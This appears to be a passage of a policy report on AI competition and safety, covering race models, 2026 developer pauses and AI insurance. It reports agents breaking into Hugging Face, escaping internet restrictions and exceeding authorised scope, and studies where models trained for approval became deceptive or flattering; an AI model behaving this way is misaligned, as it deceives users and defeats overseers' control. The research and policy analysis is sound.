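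Nuclear companies also had less to lose by cooperating than AI developers do. In INPO's early years, most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so they could help a neighbour run its reactors more safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk has proposed that they test one another's models before release. These tests would resemble INPO's inspections but would give each company a close look at its rivals' unreleased products.

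So neither organisation shows that self-regulation works without state power. The nuclear article's author thinks companies regulate themselves mainly because they fear disaster or harsher government rules, and worries that Washington can no longer credibly threaten such rules. Other governments could supply some of the pressure. The EU can already fine the Standards Authority's founders, and in November California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside developers, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

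The founders could also sign a contract imposing a large penalty on any member that released a model that hadn't passed the tests. This would make the standards harder to ignore, but also make the arrangement look more like an agreement to restrict output. Federal supervision, which the three companies originally wanted, could help with both problems.

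## Does competition make AI safer or less safe?

Developers want shared rules partly because each thinks it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Defenders of markets reply that competition usually improves products, and that a safer model is a better product. Formal models of this competition by economists and AI researchers produce opposite results, mainly because they use different assumptions about what the companies compete for and who gets hurt when something goes wrong.

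### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins, so adding safety can only lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

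A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, where neither knows how capable it is, each wins half the time if both choose a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which adds about 0.8 points to its chance of winning safely. The cut also makes its AI slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers that chance by 0.5 points. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until the two are equal, at a safety level of 0.5. Each team then has a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both had chosen complete safety.

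With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the formula is

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table applies this and the paper's other formulas to the case where e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
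| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making its own AI unsafe. The race is safer when skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Information about the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a team that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. If every team knows all the others' capabilities and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, a leader with a capability lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

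Having more teams can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### Why firms race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

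If there are enough firms, they all race even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner gains $100 billion, and that the race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that costs each firm $60 billion. With five equally matched firms, each expects $16 billion from the prize (a fifth of 80% of $100 billion) and a $12 billion loss from catastrophe, so it is $4 billion ahead. With ten firms, the prize is worth only $8 billion to each, so each expects to lose $4 billion. But a firm that quits still faces the catastrophe if the other nine continue, and it expects to lose $12 billion. All ten therefore stay in. (In the paper the risk also rises with the number of firms, which this example leaves out.)

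The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that competitive pressure explains why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. These executives may also support regulation because a rule that binds their rivals lets them slow down without falling behind.

According to the paper, giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded race it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few enough firms it makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few frontier developers. Nobody has measured whether the real industry has few enough firms for this to happen.

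### The speed of a race and of a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with coordination in a modelled scenario where three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

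The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, and none of these figures is a forecast. Because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose the assumed racing speed, the result can't show that real labs race this hard. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly halts capability research. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, taking 69 months means that labs use less than 0.1% of their computing power on that research, compared with 50% in the race. The labs' joint payoff also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting.

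The paper is more useful for separating the reasons a lab might hurry. The lab may want its profits sooner, it may ignore the danger its speed creates for other labs, or it may want to beat them. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. A lab with only the first two reasons would accept that delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, so most of the pressure to hurry must come from the desire to win. When Gan removes the contest and the disregard for the danger to other labs in both possible orders and averages the results, the contest explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

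Making labs pay for the harm they cause would address only part of the problem in this model, because each would still want to win. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% would reduce the racing risk only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

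### When rivals can watch each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while each watches the other. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety research.

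Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would then let profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. If racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than about 5% a year, both firms earn more by keeping to the safe pace. The general condition is

yearly disaster risk ≥ (1 − g) × growth in profits when both firms race

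where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

But even when both firms prefer the safe pace, each might gain by rushing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, and that they can't keep racing forever when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. Firms in this model can show restraint even though they care only about their own profits.

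*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much bleaker. It concludes that if a catastrophe would harm each competitor just as much whether it deployed first or waited, making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change its decision. That reasoning makes sense for a firm that is sure its rival will deploy anyway. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reduce the danger by pausing, and its rival may pause too.

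The two models also explain why people disagree about transparency. In the 2013 model, information about rivals only helps a team decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Their model seems to fit frontier developers better, since they make many releases and can respond to one another. The 2013 model would be closer to the case of a single decisive breakthrough.

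### Competition among the businesses that use a model

Tsoy studies a different kind of competition, for customers who care about quality. His example is a group of travel agencies that all use the same language model for their chatbots. A chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined. The companies move in this order:

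1. The provider of the language model decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on extra safety training.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each sale is

cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive accidents are, and β is how quickly more data prevents them. For example, if b is $4 and β is 0.5, accidents cost 40 cents a sale with 100 training examples and 20 cents with 400. The agency's own examples count in full. The provider's are less relevant, so the formula counts them as their number raised to a power ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's own, but they help every agency at once.

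An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. Customers who switch agencies are a gain for the agency they join but not for the industry as a whole, so each agency aims for more safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies selling similar trips (0.8 on Tsoy's measure of similarity, where 1 would mean identical) and β still at 0.5, each aims for about 2.4 times as much safety data as would maximise that profit. This is also about 12% more than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus consumers' gains from buying. Market welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the extra spending may not be excessive.

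Competition gives each agency a stronger reason to invest in safety, but adding competitors doesn't keep raising each agency's safety, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five cuts each one's safety target by about a quarter.

The provider's problem is that it pays for safety before it negotiates fees, so it can bargain for only part of the value it has created. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power and ρ is 0.5. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the provider collects about a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. With five similar agencies that pay per use, as most developers' customers do, it collects about an eighth as much, because per-use charges make the agencies sell less. The agencies would all gain by paying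 for more safety data, but they negotiate separately.

Tsoy finds that a moderate safety requirement for the provider increases both profits and market welfare when the agencies also invest, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement.

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. His model of competition covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which more training data can reduce, and he assumes that this training never makes the language model less useful. He also leaves out any race to release a more capable language model. His results therefore give good reason to expect competition to make a travel chatbot more reliable, but they don't apply to a language model that could help someone build a weapon.

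### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| Model | What firms compete for | Who suffers from poor safety | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Being first | Every team | Extra teams usually raise the risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first | Every firm | Extra firms raise the risk |
| Gan | A prize that favours early arrival | Every lab | Labs move much faster than under a common rule |
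| Fudenberg and Koh | Profits that grow with capability | Both firms | Firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high |
| Tsoy | Customers | The firm whose chatbot fails | Deployers invest more than would maximise industry profit |

Tsoy's model crucially assumes that the deployer pays for its own accidents. If strangers bore the whole cost, b would be zero in the deployer's calculation, and it would spend nothing on safety however many rivals it had. Competition strengthens the incentive to spend on safety only if customers, fines or courts have already created one.

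Frontier developers compete to sell agents to businesses that want reliability, and they also race one another to build more capable models. Competition could therefore make an agent less likely to delete a customer's files while also leading its developer to spend less time testing it for dangerous skills before release.

### Models trained to win customers

Even where customers suffer the harm, competition may reward a seller for seeming better instead of being better. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models, instructed to stay truthful, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

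Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or article. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the new messages for deception and other harmful behaviour, and people checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

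The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of five points means the trained model beat the original one 55% of the time.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harmful behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
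| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. One of the trained model's sales pitches described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

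The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, for example, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training methods. Real people did prefer the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, which suggests that the gains weren't specific to the simulated audience.

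The experiment is good evidence that training a model to win approval can make it less honest, but weaker evidence about competition between companies. The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so a monopolist that trained on its own sales would create the same pressure. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also followed from training on users' approval. The simulated customers never received the product, whereas real buyers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere next time, and competition makes that last step easier.

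Two later papers found similar effects, though neither repeats El and Zou's experiment. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made up more than four times as many facts per game. The bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) became stronger and less honest when trained to pursue their own gain, although the training didn't directly reward deception. Their language stayed bland while they made offers the other side should have refused.

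### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is strong evidence for the race models, because a developer known for caution made its willingness to pause depend on its rivals' progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm may also pause while its rival catches up, but firms that are level can pause together. Anthropic's new policy doesn't commit it to pausing when the race is close.

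Later in the year, developers held back more than you would expect in a simple race. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

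In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace development, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside developers, coordination within the industry (which antitrust law restricts) and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

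An evaluator inside a company doesn't slow it down, so this commitment would do little about the race in Gan's model. It could be more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model if the evaluators told outsiders about new capabilities before deployment, so that rivals no longer had to guess about them.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes strong financial pressure against pausing, because OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep improving their models to justify their valuations and stop customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. This pressure makes the pauses harder to dismiss as publicity, although a two-week pause is a small sacrifice compared with a lasting slowdown.

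### Customers, courts or public anger?

Pressure from customers could explain the shelved release better than the training pauses. Businesses want agents that stay within their permissions, so OpenAI may have just avoided selling a bad product. But most customers don't see a training run and can't easily reward a company for stopping one. OpenAI's revenue also kept growing quickly that summer, so it had no obvious loss of customers to reverse with the August pause.

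Legal exposure is large enough to explain a short pause. If a new model would raise OpenAI's sales of about $50 billion a year by 10%, a two-week delay would cost about $190 million in revenue. Meta's settlement over children's safety was $18 billion, so the delay would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a similar settlement by just over one percentage point. A six-month delay would cost $2.5 billion, so it would have to reduce the chance by about 14 points.

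The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The pauses followed break-ins or escapes that could lead to lawsuits, and eight states sued OpenAI in October, after it had announced the pauses. A company that expects to be sued has reason to act early. But the incidents also angered the public, alarmed employees and revealed dangers that OpenAI might have wanted to fix anyway, and any of these could have led it to pause.

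Public and legal pressure probably explain more of the training pauses than customer demand does. Liability is one of the market tools, so those tools are still relevant, but competition for customers would deserve less of the credit. The restraint might also fade if the lawsuits failed or Congress protected developers from them.

OpenAI's sales levelled off in the autumn, after it shelved the new model. Customers may have bought less because of the delay, as in the race models, but weaker overall demand or better rival products could have had the same effect.

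### Observations that would settle it

Researchers could learn much more from developers' internal records than from another theoretical model. They would need records of how long each developer tested its models, how much computing power it devoted to safety, and when it learned of a rival's plans. If developers regularly shortened testing when a rival was about to release a model, that would be strong evidence that competition reduces safety. If they lengthened it because customers were comparing reliability, the view that competition improves safety would be much more plausible.

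The next time a single developer pauses, researchers could also check whether its rivals put less computing power into capability research or use the time to get ahead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that rivals will cut back when the commitment is credible.

To test whether competition makes deployers safer, researchers could compare how often chatbots have accidents in highly competitive industries and in otherwise similar industries with little competition. They would have to count harm to customers and harm to strangers separately, because Tsoy's argument covers only accidents that hurt the deployer. They could also repeat El and Zou's experiment with buyers who receive the product and return to buy again. If the trained models became more honest in that version, reputation could correct much of the problem.

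Researchers could separate the effect of legal pressure from that of developers' own caution by comparing companies that face large lawsuits with companies whose home courts rarely award large damages. The strongest evidence of such caution would be a long pause by a developer that was behind its rivals, had suffered no recent incident and faced little legal risk.

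## Can insurers price AI risk and reduce it?

Researchers would need internal records to tell whether competition makes developers careless, and developers rarely share them. An insurer has a better chance of seeing these records because it can refuse to cover a developer that withholds them. Supporters of insurance therefore hope that insurers can act as private regulators. Sceptics doubt that anyone can price a risk this new and worry that insured developers will take less care.

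### How an insurer regulates

An insurer that covers accidents gains when its clients have fewer of them. It can charge risky clients more, make each client pay the first part of any loss, require particular safeguards, inspect, and refuse a claim if the client broke the terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists these tools, along with funding safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and did not fund the paper.

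An insurer also learns from accidents at many companies and can pass on the lessons. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) uses the example of a homeowner who fireproofs a house. This also protects the neighbours, but the homeowner gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house that becomes safer.

The same reasoning applies to the four rivals in the earlier example, each of which expected to save only $40 million from a measure they could all copy. An insurer that covered all four would save $160 million in claims, so it would have good reason to fund the measure itself. But if each rival had a different insurer, each insurer would also expect to save only $40 million.

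### The premium in the $100 million example

Suppose the law makes a developer pay for the whole $10 billion harm, and an insurer covers all of it for a premium equal to the expected loss. (Real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit.) Spending $100 million on the measure cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1%, which lowers the developer's premium by $200 million, from $300 million to $100 million.

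This works only if the insurer covers the whole loss and can check that the measure is in place.

| What the insurer covers | Can it check the measure? | Premium without the measure | Premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $10 billion | Yes | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| All $10 billion | No | $300 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| A fifth, because the developer is liable for no more | Yes | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million |
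| The first $50 million | Yes | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |

The third row shows why Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless the law makes them liable.

Even in the first row, insurance does no better than liability alone, which gives a developer that can pay damages the same reason to buy the measure. Insurance can improve on liability only if something else distorts the developer's decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this improvement a "net regulatory effect" and says it occurs when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages.

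Among frontier developers, the paper points to racing, limited assets, safety research that rivals can copy, and optimistic founders. Suppose the founders believe the chance of harm is only 0.5%. They would expect the measure to save at most $50 million and would turn it down. An insurer that put the chance at 3% would charge them $300 million, whatever they believed.

According to the paper, insurance is likely to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt third parties, and less with faulty products, because customers already punish sellers for those.

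Trout adds that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would restrain the industry. In the second row, the developer would pay $300 million whether or not it was careful, so it would cancel a release that earned only $150 million. Cancelling would reduce the harm, but even a careful developer would have to do it.

### What insurers sold in late 2026

Most businesses that had cover for AI in 2026 had it by accident, because their policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The insurance broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report.

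Insurers have been preparing to end silent cover. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes them.

| Form | What it removes from a general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
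| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under the part that covers products and completed work |

The Information found that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

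These numbers overstate the retreat. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and Bloomberg Law says few exclusions have reached customers so far. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about uninsurable AI will prove exaggerated, since existing policies pay some AI claims.

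Some of the wording is alarming, though. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that a plaintiff could then remove a company's cover just by alleging that AI was involved. (CSIS is a Washington think tank. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, paid for the report.) Verisk is also considering an exclusion for AI agents.

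Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that its chief executive warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh negotiates for buyers, so it has its own reasons to want broad policies.

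A few specialists sell cover written for AI. The limits below are the sellers' figures.

| Seller | What it covers | Most it will pay one client |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than the level agreed beforehand | $50 million |
| AIUC | AI agents | $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented facts and breaches of regulations | $25 million |

Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small American businesses from 1 January 2027. It will cover AI agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Buyers also have to read specialist policies closely, because Bloomberg Law found some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model and others that exclude "black-box" systems the buyer can't explain, which could rule out most language models.

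Frontier developers need far more cover than these sellers offer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is at most 3% of the $10 billion harm in the example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". As an insurer, he has an interest in saying this, but brokers agree that there is a shortage.

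### A certificate that comes with insurance

AIUC ties its insurance cover to a standard called AIUC-1. Before an AI agent is certified, an outside auditor reviews its code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks it with thousands of hostile prompts. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm AIUC has approved to do these audits, described the process in a press release. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts the number of tests at about 5,000, including attempts to make the agent ignore its restrictions or leak data. AIUC requires new evaluations every quarter, according to CSIS.

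This is much closer to what a bank wants to know about an agent than a SOC 2 report, which covers the vendor's security controls. But AIUC launched the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests and sells the insurance, so it has an interest in issuing certificates. The insurance partly offsets that interest, because those whose capital backs a policy lose money when a certified agent fails. The certificate is too new to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. It also covers agents that companies deploy, not a developer's unreleased models.

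### Boilers, factories and hackers

Supporters of AI insurance most often cite precedents from the industrial age. In the 19th century steam boilers exploded often, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the ones it insured. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) credits insurers with building the inspection system behind boiler safety, but gives no accident figures. Better steel, engineering codes and state laws must also have helped.

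Boilers were well suited to this approach. An inspector could find a crack or a faulty valve, and the same fault was about as dangerous one year as the next. An explosion at one factory didn't cause explosions at others.

In the 1910s, most American states made employers pay for injuries at work, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. This is encouraging, but machines and working practices were also changing, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the insurers' work from the effect of making employers pay.

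Insurance against hacking is probably a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and the insurer can't easily see what its client is doing. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the history of this insurance and concluded that it largely failed as regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked clients shallow questions and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. CSIS agrees that insurers priced the risk without controlling it.

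*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, is more positive about insurers' influence. It says their questionnaires and discounts raised security standards across the economy, but it offers no data on breaches.

Trout thinks cyber insurers have improved recently. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have converged on requiring a few proven controls, such as a second login step. But he says that after a breach, some insurers bring in lawyers who stop the investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. This may reduce what the insurer pays out without making the client any harder to hack.

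These cases suggest that insurers reduce harm when they can assess the danger and the law makes it hard to avoid paying for the damage. AI only partly meets the first condition. Anyone with access can test a model cheaply, which was never true of a nuclear reactor. But developers restrict access to their most capable models, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

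### When one fault hits every client

Insurers also apply a standard list of nine criteria to decide whether they can insure a risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in October 2025 that generative AI fails three of them outright. Two of the three concern the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, according to CSIS.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that run chatbots on the same model, and each has a 1% chance every year of a $10 million loss. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years, so $200 million will nearly always be enough. If the losses all come from a single fault in the model, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

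The average loss is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available instead of $200 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the total premium rises from $110 million to $600 million.

Insurers also have little loss history to work from. CSIS lists losses and claims over false AI output ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for an answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $110 million, in a defamation claim against Google.

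Trout replies that nuclear insurers had almost no data either. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident in about every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. This is a good answer to the claim that insurers can't price anything without a long record, provided both figures describe the same kind of accident. But a frontier model may be out of date within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

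### Nuclear power's shared bill

The Price-Anderson Act sets up two layers of funding for nuclear accidents. Each American nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else victims need.

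CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI, and describes a rough proposal from a group that includes insurers, AIUC and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Under that proposal, a developer would carry about $500 million of private insurance, and the industry would fund a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

Under this arrangement, the developer's insurer would pay the first $500 million of the $10 billion harm in the example. If six frontier developers split the rest equally, each would pay about $1.6 billion. The developer that could prevent the accident would then save only about $42 million by buying the measure ($32 million from its share of the pool and $10 million from its premium), so it wouldn't buy it.

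Its five rivals would together save about $158 million, so they would have a strong reason to insist that it did. Something like this happened in nuclear power, where operators inspect one another's plants. But a nuclear operator also stands to lose its own reactor in an accident. For AI, it would be safer to bill the responsible developer first and its rivals only for what it couldn't pay.

CSIS also points out that a nuclear accident happens at a known reactor, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Congress would have to define in advance which losses counted. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

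### A fee for each training run

Price-Anderson originally offered operators a government guarantee too, for a fee based on a plant's maximum power. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this fee gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen a plant's size. He proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run based on its risk.

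Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn more. In simplified form, the main part of the score is

score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

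If 30% of experts say that a disaster has a 1% chance, and respondents predicted that only 15% would say so, those who said 1% score log 2. An expert who believes that most of the others are answering honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

The method rewards experts for honesty and effort, but they could all be honest and diligent and still be wrong. It is also unclear how much a developer would gain from being careful. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same flaw as a computing tax, unless the experts knew about each developer's precautions and the fee reflected them.

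Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each gave $6.25 million towards the $100 million measure, the formula would set its total funding at $100 million (4 × 2.5 = 10, and 10² = 100), so the government would add $75 million. If one developer gave $25 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want, which is the kind that each hopes somebody else will pay for. Developers could cheat by funding one another's preferred projects, so the government would have to watch for collusion.

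### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes the same for AI. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the bond each year, and that investors would want a yearly payment, or coupon, equal to that loss plus four to six times that amount, for a total of 10% to 14%.

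Here is how a three-year, $400 million bond would work with a multiple of five:

1. Five developers set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle. Investors put in $400 million, which the vehicle keeps in safe assets.
2. The developers pay investors a coupon of 2% + (5 × 2%) = 12%, or $48 million a year. Each developer's share is $9.6 million.
3. If no defined disaster (the trigger) occurs, investors get their $400 million back after three years, having collected $144 million.
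4. If one does occur, the vehicle pays out up to $400 million for the damage, and investors lose that money.

On average, investors would lose $8 million a year and collect $48 million. The $40 million difference compensates them for not knowing whether the 2% estimate is right. They may want more, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares.

The trigger for a payout could be a court award, which is accurate but slow. It could also be a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a set amount of resources, which would allow a quick payout but might miss a disaster nobody had thought of. A third option is to pay when industry-wide losses pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about whose model was to blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

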